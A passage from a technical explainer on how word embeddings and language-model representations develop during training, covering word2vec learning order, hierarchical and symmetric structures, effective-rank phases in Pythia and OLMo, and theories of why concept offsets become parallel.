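In the example, the plant–animal mode is stronger than the two finer modes because two animals occur together more often than an animal and a plant. With a starting variance of 0.0001, the plant–animal mode reaches half its final strength at time 7.8, and the finer modes reach half of theirs at time 14.5. At time 11, the plant–animal mode is at 98% of its final strength, while the finer modes are at 11%.

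Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for complete binary trees of any depth if M* depends only on distance in the tree. The leading mode for a split near the root is at least as strong as the one for a split further down, and splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues. Word2vec should therefore learn all splits at the same level at about the same time.

Nava and Wyart tested the predicted shape, but not when it forms during training, on thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading directions of embeddings computed from M* matched the predicted ones much better than they did when the words were shuffled. The same was true of the output vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. Their theory also reproduces a pattern that Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch had found in language models: the offset from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the general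 concept's own vector. The earlier explanation was that a model should be able to change a bird into a fish without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart's model produces nearly the same angles from word statistics alone.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied the deep linear networks of their 2013 paper, now trained to predict an item's properties, for example that a canary can fly. Each mode links a group of items to a group of properties, and the network again learns stronger modes sooner. If properties pass down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations, broad distinctions have stronger modes than fine ones. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Earlier simulations of a nonlinear network had shown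 the same sequence.

Learning in waves makes the network temporarily learn falsehoods. After it separates animals from plants, but before it separates birds from fish, its estimate for "a salmon can fly" rises. The estimate falls once the network learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with a single layer of weights never makes such temporary errors. It learns all modes at the same rate, so hierarchical data alone does not produce the waves. The waves also require weights that multiply one another, as in word2vec.

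The order can also reverse. If the entry for two plants or two animals in the four-word example were −0.3 instead of 0.4, the plant–animal eigenvalue would fall to 0.5 and the finer ones would rise to 1.3, so the model would learn the fine distinctions first. Saxe and colleagues use statistics like these to explain why people sometimes learn middle-level categories such as *bird* before *animal*.

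Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the argument to next-token prediction, using a table of which words can follow which contexts. They derived the learning order under two simplifications, a squared-error loss and freely adjustable context vectors. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a plant. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), its predictions separated animals from plants, and finer classes followed between epochs 40 and 200. This is direct evidence about learning order in a transformer, but the dataset was tiny and artificial, and the result concerns the model's predictions rather than the arrangement of its vectors.

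A study of a larger model seems to show the opposite order. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features, to checkpoints of an English–Japanese model. Among 100 sampled features per checkpoint, those tied to particular tokens tended to appear before those for abstract concepts. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a direction can separate animals from plants across the whole vocabulary while most individual features still respond to single tokens. "Broad before fine" applies to modes and does not mean that a language model learns abstract ideas before individual words.

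### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any symmetry of the co-occurrence table, meaning any way of rearranging the words that leaves its entries unchanged. The symmetry determines which patterns are possible and which must have equal eigenvalues, but how strong each pattern is depends on the text.

They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One symmetry raises every chord by the same interval, and another flips chords upside down, which exchanges major and minor. They replaced each entry of M* with the average over all chord pairs that these operations make equivalent, which kept 82% of the variation. The strongest two modes put the major and minor chords on interleaved circles. Raising a chord by a semitone moves it 150 degrees around its circle, so raising it by a fifth (seven semitones) moves it 1,050 degrees, 30 short of three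 full turns. Neighbors on each circle are therefore a fifth apart, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. Unlike the strongest pattern for the months, this one is not the slowest-varying pattern along the scale.

The average cosine between predicted and actual chord vectors was 0.98. It was 0.91 for ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, but there the strengths were estimated from the model's own hidden states. The ChordBERT result therefore shows that the model has the symmetry, but not whether the symmetry comes from co-occurrence.

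For stars, the relevant distance is the angle between them in the sky. The theory then predicts a block of three equal modes, which place the stars on a sphere, followed by a block of five and a block of seven. Storan and colleagues examined hidden states for 188 stars and constellations in the 123-billion-parameter model Mistral Large 2. The blocks appeared in roughly this order, and the average cosine with true sky positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 after shuffling. Five of the seven models they checked had the same order.

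The evidence from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues kept only the four of 24 astronomy books whose co-occurrence counts correlated with sky positions. Embeddings from these books reached a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. This selection favors the theory, though it did not guarantee a sphere. In simulations, reaching 0.92 took about 32 to 64 times as much text. Neither the chord nor the star experiments followed a model through training. If the S-curves apply, a model would learn the three directions of the sphere together, as it does the two directions of a circle.

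### Several structures at once

A word can be associated with a time of year and also have binary attributes such as gender or number. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues modeled this combination by assuming that season and the binary attributes affect co-occurrence independently. The logarithm again turns the product of their effects into a sum, so each PMI mode except the constant one depends only on the season or on a single attribute. The circle and the parallelograms then lie in perpendicular directions, so neither distorts the other.

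Trees can similarly coexist with attributes. Saxe and colleagues note that *male* and *female* apply across distant branches of the animal kingdom, so gender forms a mode that cuts across the hierarchy. The offset from *hen* to *rooster* could therefore be parallel to the one from *cow* to *bull*, even though the offsets between species are not parallel. The eigenvalues determine the order in which a model learns these modes, so it can learn a strong attribute such as gender after a broad split in the tree but before a finer one.

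## Do language models begin with the same word statistics, one direction at a time?

Word2vec can learn only from statistics about pairs of words. A transformer predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, so its embeddings can also reflect statistics about three or more tokens. If transformers learn the way word2vec does, pair statistics should shape their embeddings first, and should do so one mode at a time. Experiments support the first prediction fairly well. The second is much harder to check with existing measurements.

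### Why pairs come first

The order of the statistics is the subject of work by Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*. They began with a small network that adds up the embeddings of its input tokens, passes each coordinate of the sum through a nonlinear function σ, and compares the result with an output vector for every possible answer. Suppose the input consists of two tokens with embeddings a and b, and the right answer has the output vector u. A training step then moves a in the direction

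σ′(a + b) u

minus a correction for the answers that the model already predicts. Here σ′ is the slope of σ, and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. Near zero, the slope of a smooth function is roughly a constant plus a multiple of its input, so the direction is roughly

c₁u + 2c₂(a + b)u

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on σ.

When we average this over all the training examples that contain the first token, the term c₁u becomes an average of output vectors, weighted by how often each answer goes with that token. It depends on nothing else about the data. The other term contains b, so it also depends on which answers go with which partner tokens. But b is tiny when training starts. If its coordinates are around 0.01 and the constants are similar in size, the term with b is about 1% as large as the first. A term that involves two other tokens has two tiny factors, so it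 is about 0.01% as large as the first.

Yao and colleagues proved a general version. If the embeddings have d dimensions and the starting weights have a typical size of d^(−γ), with γ above ½, then a term involving m other tokens is smaller than the first term by a factor of order d^(−mγ). With 128 dimensions and γ = 1, each additional token makes the term about 128 times smaller. This difference disappears as the embedding values grow during training, and statistics about longer combinations can then affect the embeddings as strongly as the simple ones.

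The proof assumes that σ is a polynomial, while the main experiments used ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Yao and colleagues point out that a polynomial can approximate ReLU over a fixed range, but the slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 however small its input, so shrinking the starting weights does not shrink the terms that involve other tokens. The proof therefore does not strictly cover these experiments.

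### Learning to add

In one experiment, the network learned to add two numbers from 1 to 40, each with its own embedding. Adding 5 gives answers from 6 to 45, and adding 6 gives answers from 7 to 46, so 5 and 6 share 39 of 40 answers. The cosine between their answer distributions is 39/40, or 0.975, compared with 0.25 for 5 and 35. Numbers that are close in value therefore have similar answer distributions, and after 100 passes through the data, the embeddings formed a smooth line in numerical order.

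By pass 1,100 the odd and even numbers had separated. The distribution of answers for each number does not show this split, since by that measure 5 is more similar to 6 than to 7. The split appears when the partner is included, because an even answer always comes with an odd partner for 5 and an even partner for 6. The line therefore reflects statistics about a number and its answer, while the split also depends on the partner.

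The line should appear in every run, but the later pattern varies. When Yao and colleagues changed only the random seed, the final embeddings matched a different wave-like pattern in the same three-way statistics. The odd–even split is the fastest of these waves because it alternates with every number. Word2vec is more predictable because the eigenvalues of its table determine which pattern appears.

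The ordering makes some tasks slow to learn. If sums wrap around after 40, as hours do on a clock, every number appears with every answer equally often. In this task, the embeddings at first pointed in nearly the same direction and the network made little progress. Later they formed a ring. A model like word2vec, which uses only pairwise statistics, would never separate these numbers, because the PMI of every pair is zero.

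In a sharper test of this explanation, the network had to add two numbers from 1 to 20 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by M. Every input number has the same distribution of answers if M divides 20 exactly, and otherwise the distributions differ slightly. For M = 4, 5, 10 and 20, which all divide 20, the network needed thousands of passes to reach 95% accuracy, while for the other values it typically needed a few hundred. The slow values of M are scattered among the fast ones, so the number of possible answers can't explain the difference.

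A network with only an attention layer also learned the line before the odd–even split. It developed structured embeddings for clock-style addition too, but never learned to solve that task. Structured embeddings therefore don't guarantee that the rest of a model can use them.

### The check on a language model

A transformer's hidden state includes the current token's embedding, so part of the training signal for the embedding of *king* is a plain average of the output vectors of the tokens that follow *king*, with no tiny factors shrinking it. Signals that pass through attention bring in earlier tokens, but weights that start small shrink them. This derivation leaves out the normalization steps of real transformers, which rescale small vectors to a standard size, so it gives a reason to expect the same order but does not prove it.

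Yao and colleagues tested the prediction by training a model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text. For the 200 most frequent tokens they studied, they compared the cosines between the tokens' embeddings with the cosines between the distributions of the tokens that follow them. The correlation between the two rose quickly from nearly zero, peaked at the very beginning of training, and then declined gradually to a stable level above zero. So this model's embeddings first reflect a table of pairs, as in word2vec, and later come to reflect something else as well.

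It is less clear what later training adds to the simple statistics. Yao and colleagues also tried to predict the embedding cosines from statistics that include one earlier token, using a formula fitted on some tokens and tested on others. The error fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of training. But these richer statistics contain the simple ones. If the formula puts all its weight on an earlier token that is nearly always present, such as *the*, it nearly reproduces the plain next-token distribution. A low error early in training therefore does not show when the earlier tokens began to matter. The evidence that the simple statistics come first is mainly the early peak and the decline after it.

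The table of pairs also differs from word2vec's in that it records only which token comes immediately next, while word2vec counts words within a window on both sides. Some of the same shapes still appear. In the 36-billion-token text, the next-token distributions of the weekdays form a cycle, and those of numbers form a curve in numerical order.

In these results, models learn statistics in order of how many tokens they involve, whereas word2vec's S-curves show it learning the modes of a single table from strongest to weakest. Both could be true of a transformer, which might learn the strong modes of the next-token table before the weaker ones while gradually learning statistics about longer contexts. Yao and colleagues did not track individual modes of the table in their language model, so their experiment can't confirm this.

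### Similarity between words over training

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) provide a much longer record in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*. They examined the token embeddings in 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3. At each checkpoint, they checked whether words that people consider similar were closer together, using sources including SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs with human similarity ratings.

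In Pythia, agreement with SimLex reached roughly its final level within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. The pattern in OLMo was very similar. Papadimitriou and Prince also used simple yes-or-no measures of grammar, such as whether two words are the same part of speech. In Pythia, agreement with these measures peaked at around 15% of training, then settled at a lower level. In OLMo, agreement on parts of speech rose steeply at about the same point and kept rising.

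The embeddings represent the relationship between similar things, such as *car* and *truck*, much better than the relationship between different things that often occur together, such as *car* and *road*. In the final Pythia model, distances had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings for the first kind of pair and 0.21 for the second. For GloVe, which counts words within a window as word2vec does, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50.

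The difference between the two kinds of table may explain this, although the study did not test this explanation. *Car* and *truck* are followed by much the same words, so they are close together in next-token statistics. *Car* and *road* often appear in the same window, which strongly affects GloVe's embeddings, but the words that follow them are not especially similar. If this explanation is right, the claim that language models start from word pairs needs a qualification, because the pair statistics their embeddings start from emphasize which words can replace each other, whereas the leading modes of word2vec mostly represented topics.

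### Frequent words first

Papadimitriou and Prince also measured how quickly the distances among different groups of words approached their final arrangement. They divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups of 100. The 100 most frequent words settled markedly faster than even the next 100. Function words such as *the* and *of* settled faster than nouns and verbs, but they are also the most frequent words, so the study can't separate the effect of word type from that of frequency.

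The gradient argument predicts this head start. In the small network, the rate at which a token's embedding changes is proportional to how often the token occurs. In Pythia, however, the embeddings of frequent words changed less per occurrence than those of rarer words. The optimizer may contribute to this difference because it rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The gradient argument ignores this rescaling.

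Less frequent words also kept traces of their random starting positions. Among the 100 most frequent words, the distances between words before training had no correlation with their final distances. Most of the other groups, all drawn from the 1,000 most common English words, showed some correlation, so words that happened to start close together tended to end up slightly closer. The effect was generally stronger for less frequent words. Among nouns, verbs and other words with a specific meaning, the correlation exceeded 0.1.

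Some of the arrangement in Pythia depends on the random seed, whereas in the word2vec theory the final arrangement depends only on the text. The seed's effects are unlikely to differ from word to word in a consistent way, so they should make offsets noisier without creating parallel structure.

The embeddings kept changing long after their agreement with human ratings had leveled off. Distances increasingly reflected frequency, as words of similar frequency rank moved closer together throughout training. Between step 20,000 and the end, the pairs whose distance shrank most were technical nouns and their plurals, such as *qubit* and *qubits* or *fermion* and *fermions*. The offset from singular to plural therefore became shorter for these nouns, but we can't tell from the distance within each pair whether it also became more parallel to other plural offsets.

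None of these measurements show whether offsets are parallel. For example, if *man* is at (0, 0), *woman* at (0, 1), *king* at (3, 0) and *queen* at (3, 1), the offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are identical. Moving *queen* to (3, −1) makes the two offsets point in opposite directions, but it changes only one of the six distances between the words. The distance between *woman* and *queen* grows from 3 to 3.61, so agreement with similarity ratings would hardly change. Early agreement shows that the embeddings are organized by meaning within the first tenth of training, but a concept's offsets might become parallel before or after that.

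### The output side

In Pythia and OLMo, the output vectors, which together form the unembedding, are separate from the input embeddings. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the output vectors came to agree with human ratings at about the same time as the input vectors. But the correlation between output-vector distances and input-vector distances was fairly low. It peaked at around 15% of training and then fell.

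One would expect a low correlation from the next-token table, because the input vector of *king* initially depends on which tokens follow *king*, while its output vector depends on the contexts that come before it. The word2vec theory avoids this complication by using tied weights.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one set of directions, or features, to the output vectors of all tokens at 32 checkpoints, so that only a small share of the features describes any one token. Each feature keeps its identity across checkpoints, so they could follow its direction and strength through training. They then looked for the period when several kinds of change coincided, such as features growing, shrinking and rotating.

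In the three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, change was greatest between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. In OLMo-2-7B, it was greatest between about steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1% to 3% of the main training stage, but this peak did not stand out clearly from chance (p = 0.12). The evidence for an early peak is therefore strong for Pythia but only suggestive for OLMo.

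Word categories appeared in the output vectors at about the same time. He and colleagues trained probes on the output vectors of Pythia-160M to recognize 35 broad WordNet categories, such as animals. The probes' median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) before training to 87% at the end. By the researchers' criterion, all 35 categories had become readable by step 1,000. From step 512 onward, probes for facts about the token alone, such as its frequency and length, could not explain the result.

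Step 1,000 is much earlier than the 10,000 steps that agreement with SimLex took, but the two figures come from different measurements on models of very different sizes. A probe needs only one direction that separates animals from everything else, while agreement with SimLex depends on many distances, including those between words in the same category.

Some of the language models' features appear to fade during training, whereas word2vec's modes only grow and level off. In the two smaller Pythia models, some features peaked early and then faded, others persisted, and others appeared late. Nearly all features in Pythia-6.9B persisted, and most in OLMo-2-7B appeared late. The evidence for fading depends heavily on the earliest checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features faded, but only 0.02% did when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256.

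They also rescaled the output vectors at each checkpoint to remove overall growth, so a feature can appear to fade just because others are growing. Word2vec's modes would show the same effect. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, the strongest mode's share of the embeddings' total strength falls from 99% at time 1.15 to 67% at time 4, even though its strength doubles over that period. The variety of growth patterns is therefore weaker evidence against the word2vec picture than it seems.

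The timing depends on how fast the output vectors learn as well as on the text. He et al. trained small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in this learning rate. The typical feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06. In the word2vec theory, a higher learning rate speeds up every mode equally, but different parts of a transformer can develop at different speeds, and the output vectors can lag behind the rest.

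In Pythia-1B, the output vectors did lag behind the hidden states. He and colleagues combined hidden states from step 256 with output vectors from step 1,000. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, this gave a next-token loss 1.50 lower than using the output vectors from step 256. That is a large drop, given that guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. Early in training, then, a hidden state can contain information that the model's predictions do not yet reflect.

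### How many directions are in use?

If a transformer learned directions one after another, the number of directions in use should grow over training. Counting them requires a rule for weak directions. Suppose p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a set of vectors' total variance along its main perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is only 1.18, because directions with very little variance add little to it.

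The S-curve formula gives the effective rank of word2vec's embeddings at any time. For three modes with eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1 and a starting variance of 0.0001, treating each mode's strength as its variance, the values are:

| Time | What has happened | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All directions are equally weak | 3.00 |
| 1.15 | The strongest mode is at half strength | 1.04 |
| 4 | Two modes are learned | 1.90 |
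| End | All three modes are learned | 2.29 |

Random starting vectors use all directions equally, so the effective rank first drops sharply as the strongest mode comes to dominate. It then rises each time the model learns another mode. When the modes are well separated, the effective rank can't fall again, because each new mode is weaker than the earlier ones and so makes the modes' shares more even.

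In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 text sequences through each checkpoint of several language models and calculated the effective rank of the hidden states at the last token of each sequence. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. In all of them, the effective rank went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily.

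The effective rank first collapsed. This phase coincided with the warmup, when developers gradually raise the learning rate at the start of training. In Pythia the warmup ends at step 1,430, or 1% of training. The text that OLMo-2-7B produced at step 1,000 was repetitive and had little to do with the prompt. In the second phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the third, it fell again as the variance became more concentrated in the strongest directions. OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in its training on about 4 trillion tokens. The phases were similar in other layers and on other text.

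During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. About 89% of the phrases compared were at most five tokens long. The match peaked toward the end of the expansion and then leveled off or declined slightly. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the compression. These results fit the idea that models learn statistics about short contexts before those about longer ones, though Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

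### Why the number falls again

The collapse and the expansion both resemble word2vec, but the compression has no counterpart in the solved model. To explain the compression, Li and colleagues analyzed a small linear network that sorts inputs into classes, which stand for the possible next tokens. Each direction in this network grows at a rate proportional to its current strength, as in the early part of word2vec's S-curve. Frequent classes also separate before rare ones.

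In the simulation, the frequent classes separated first, and the directions in use lined up with them. The network then became more confident about these classes by spreading them out along its available directions, which raised the effective rank. When the rare classes began to separate, there was no spare direction left, so the network reused the ones it had. The strongest direction grew fastest because it was already the strongest, and the effective rank fell as a result.

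The compression disappeared when all classes were equally frequent, when the network had enough dimensions for all the classes, or when Li and colleagues replaced the usual loss for next-token prediction with a squared error. With the squared error, the effective rank rose quickly and leveled off. Growth stops once the outputs reach their targets, whereas a model trained with the usual loss can always reduce that loss a little by becoming more confident in the right answer.

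The simplified word2vec model uses a squared error and weights every word pair equally. It shares only the shortage of dimensions with a language model, so its effective rank should not fall, as the simulation implies. Real word2vec lacks both the squared error and the equal weighting that protect the simplified model from such a fall. When Karkada and colleagues compared the two, real word2vec's weights kept growing late in training, but nobody seems to have checked whether its effective rank eventually falls.

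The explanation is plausible but untested in a transformer. The small network has no attention, and its inputs do not affect one another during training. Changing the loss or evening out token frequencies in a real language model would be a much stronger test.

The rise in effective rank during the expansion doesn't show that language models learn one direction at a time, because effective rank also rises when many directions of similar strength grow together. Even a strict sequence would look smooth if it had hundreds of small steps. In addition, Li and colleagues measured hidden states, which combine many tokens of context, while the word2vec theory is about the embeddings of single words. Testing the theory properly would require following individual directions of the token embeddings through closely spaced early checkpoints and comparing their order with that of the modes of the next-token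 table.

Effective rank can fall without concepts being lost or offsets changing direction. In the solved four-word model, the rectangle formed by *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* has an effective rank of 1.89. Doubling its length in the royalty direction lowers this to 1.42, but the gender offsets remain exactly parallel.

Weak directions can also matter a lot. Li and colleagues tested the final Pythia-1B on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. The model scored 83.8% normally, 84.9% with the ten strongest directions removed from its hidden states, and 22.5% with only those ten kept, which is slightly worse than guessing.

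## Why would next-token prediction make concept differences parallel?

Language models are trained to give the next token the right probability, not to complete analogies. Two theories describe the vectors this task produces if training continues for long enough. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from hidden concepts and argue that the offsets between output vectors become parallel. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, start from a table of which words can follow which contexts. In their theory, offsets can also end up far from parallel.

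### Hidden concepts

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a list of binary concepts determines the next word, and each combination of concepts has its own word. A context can settle some concepts and leave others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the next word could be *king* or *queen*. With these two concepts, there are four words and nine kinds of context. One kind leaves both concepts open, four settle only one ("My brother is a"), and four settle both ("My brother rules the kingdom, so he is a").

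Write f(x) for the vector of context x and g for a word's output vector. The probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of f(x)·g, so the ratio between two words depends only on their offset:

log [ p(king | x) / p(queen | x) ] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

As Lee and colleagues note, this covers only the last hidden state.

### When the log-odds match

Suppose 60% of people in the text are male, whether or not they are royal. In a context that leaves gender open, *king* is then 1.5 times as likely as *queen*, which gives log-odds of 0.41. If the model predicts the same ratio for *man* and *woman* in the same contexts, the offsets *king* − *queen* and *man* − *woman* both have an inner product of 0.41 with each of these context vectors. If two of the context vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both offsets must equal (0.41, 0.41), the only vector in the plane with those inner products.

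Jiang and colleagues proved this for any number of concepts, but only for the directions spanned by contexts that leave gender open. "My brother is a" rules out *queen*, which makes the log-odds infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover any further directions that such contexts span.

The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", both *man* and *woman* have a true probability of zero in this model, so the text does not determine the ratio between them. The theorem still requires the trained model to make that ratio 1.5. Jiang and colleagues say that independent concepts satisfy the condition, but independence only determines ratios between words that can occur. In the two-concept example, all four words can occur only in the context that specifies neither concept, and the single inner product from that context is not enough to determine a direction.

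If a concept depends directly on k others, Jiang and colleagues prove only that its offsets lie in a space of at most 2^k dimensions.

### When a context rules words out

Their second argument uses the contexts that the first one leaves out. A model can never give *queen* a probability of exactly zero after "My brother is a", but it can always get closer by making the offset from *queen* to *king* longer. No offset is therefore best, and many directions can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The direction gradient descent follows depends on its implicit bias, which is the tendency of a training method to reach one particular solution among many that fit equally well.

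Let "My brother is a" have the fixed vector (2, 1) and "My sister is a" the vector (−2, 1). For an offset (x, y) from a feminine word to its masculine partner, Jiang and colleagues' simplified loss is

exp(−(2x + y)) + exp(−(2x − y))

Both terms shrink toward zero along (1, 1) and also along (1, −1), which are at right angles. But when y is positive, the second term is larger and its gradient pulls y down. When y is negative, the first term pulls it up. Meanwhile x keeps growing, so the offset turns toward (1, 0), the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Every gender offset faces the same two contexts and therefore turns the same way, even if two offsets start out in opposite directions. With very small steps, the solution is:

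| Time | *woman* to *man* | *queen* to *king* | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| 0.6 | (1, 0.66) | (1, −0.66) | 0.39 |
| 6 | (2, 0.42) | (2, −0.42) | 0.92 |
| 47 | (3, 0.26) | (3, −0.26) | 0.985 |
| 364 | (4, 0.16) | (4, −0.16) | 0.997 |

Most of the alignment happens early, and the rest takes very long because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the offsets grow.

Jiang and colleagues proved that all offsets of a concept converge to one direction under this loss. They extended the proof to the case where the context vectors are trained at the same time, assuming that all vectors start equally long and perpendicular to one another. Random vectors in many dimensions nearly meet both conditions. When the context vectors are trained too, the offsets also align with the difference between the two context vectors.

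The weak point is that the loss includes only two contexts, and each determines only gender. A real model must also distinguish *king* from *man*. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three concepts where the contexts determine only the first two. In that example, the offsets for the second concept are parallel only between words that have the same value for the first. The model needs a wider range of contexts to make them all parallel.

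### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the full problem behaves like the simplified one by generating data from random networks of three to seven concepts. The concepts depended on one another, so the log-odds did not match. They trained lookup tables, with one vector per context and one per word, using the usual loss. The average cosine between a concept's output offsets rose rapidly as the loss fell, reaching 0.97 to 1.00. With 12 concepts and many contexts and words missing, the average was 0.90 for output offsets and 0.55 for the corresponding differences between contexts.

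Jiang and colleagues also examined the finished LLaMA-2-7B. Its output offsets for the same concept were somewhat aligned, while those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence aligned best with output offsets for languages. They also tested pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "wide" and "narrow". The average cosine between a context difference and the matching output offset was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for mismatched pairs. They consider this partial alignment strong support for the theory. The cosine has the right sign, but it is very small compared with the simulated values of about 0.98, and we can't tell from a finished model how the alignment formed.

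*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) extends the hidden-concept idea to concepts with more than two values. It derives that a context's vector is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept given that context. This would explain why probes can read concepts from hidden states, though this readability is a weaker property than parallel offsets.

### A free vector for every context

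Zhao and colleagues analyze next-token prediction without assuming any concepts. They list all the distinct contexts in a text and replace the network with one vector per context and one per word, all free to take any value. They then minimize cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction, plus a small penalty on long vectors. They use the solution as the penalty shrinks to zero as a proxy for the result of very long training. Researchers have proved that the two agree in some simpler problems, but using this proxy here is a heuristic.

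In this solution, the inner products between contexts and words have two parts. One stays finite and sets the right ratios between the probabilities of the words that follow a context. The other grows without limit and separates those words from the ones that never follow it. The growing part eventually dominates, so the final directions depend on which words can follow a context but not on how often they do. A word that follows a context 1% of the time affects these directions as much as one that follows it half the time.

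To approximate the growing part, write 1 for each word that can follow a context and 0 for each that cannot, then subtract the context's average. Here are three of the nine contexts from the two-concept example:

| Context | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My brother is a" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "The ruler of a kingdom is a" | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "My brother rules the kingdom, so he is a" | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

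A rectangular table like this has singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. They come in pairs, with one pattern of scores across words and one across contexts, and the singular value is the strength of the pair. As in word2vec, a word's coordinate along a pattern is its score in that pattern times the square root of the strength.

The contexts that settle one concept contribute only to the gender pattern or the royalty pattern. Those that settle both single out one word, which contributes equally to gender, royalty and their product. The cosine between the two gender offsets is again (a − p)/(a + p), where a is now the singular value for gender and p the one for the product:

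| Contexts in the text | a | p | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that settle one concept | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| All nine | 1.73 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Only those that settle both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A complete set of contexts gives a cosine of only 0.27 here, but it gave nearly parallel offsets in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. The number of dimensions may explain the difference. The free-vector theory assumes at least as many dimensions as words, which is enough to represent the product of gender and royalty. Jiang and colleagues used only as many dimensions as concepts. Two dimensions can represent gender and royalty but not their product, and without the product the cosine is 1. The high cosines in the simulations may therefore come from having too few dimensions rather than from the implicit bias in the theorem. Running the simulations with more dimensions than concepts would help to decide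 between these explanations.

This explanation assumes that a model with too few dimensions to represent every pattern keeps the strongest ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also expect this, and found it in a small simulation with squared error. Nobody has proved it for cross-entropy.

### From directions to readable categories

In real text, individual patterns rarely correspond to a named concept. Zhao and Thrampoulidis computed these patterns for 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Single patterns had no recognizable meaning, but combinations of their signs did. Words with positive scores in the first two patterns were verbs. The sign of the third separated past from present tense, and the fifth separated *-ing* forms from other present-tense verbs. Wikipedia text produced groups such as months, numbers and units, and GPT-2's output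 vectors also formed recognizable groups.

Five patterns allow 32 combinations of signs, some of which contain no recognizable group. Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged the groups by eye and chose the number of patterns to combine that gave the clearest groups, so their examples are probably better than typical.

A readable category also does not guarantee parallel offsets. Going from *walk* to *walked* and from *go* to *went* could both flip the sign of the third pattern, while the two offsets still differ in every other pattern.

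### Squared error and cross-entropy

To get a formula for the learning order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace cross-entropy with the squared difference between the inner products and the centered table. With this loss, each pattern follows its own S-curve, as in word2vec, and the model learns stronger patterns first. In the nine-context example, all patterns start at a strength of 0.0001. Gender and royalty reach half strength at time 2.8, and their product does at 4.6. The cosine between the two gender offsets rises from 0 to a peak of 0.94 at about time 2.8, then falls to 0.55 at time 4.6 and 0.27 at the end.

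Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, found that the cosine between offsets can rise and fall like this in a two-layer linear network that learns two concepts with squared error. They assume that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden vectors. The final cosine is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the geometric mean of two ratios, the strength of the product relative to the concept in the inputs and the same ratio in the targets. If the product is a quarter as strong as the concept in both the inputs and the targets, the final cosine is 0.6. It is 1 only if the product is missing from the inputs or the targets. In a deep network trained on images of 3D shapes, the cosine also did not rise steadily, and it leveled off well below 1.

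Cross-entropy makes the course of training harder to calculate because raising one word's probability lowers the others', so the patterns affect one another. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simulation, the strengths grew without limit but kept the same order as with squared error. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, analyzed the special case in which each context has one possible next word and all words are equally common. They found independent S-curves only while the inner products are small. After that, growth slows exponentially. With two candidate words, a lead of 5 in the inner product leaves an error of 0.7% in the probability, and a lead of 10 leaves 0.005%, so very little error remains to drive further change.

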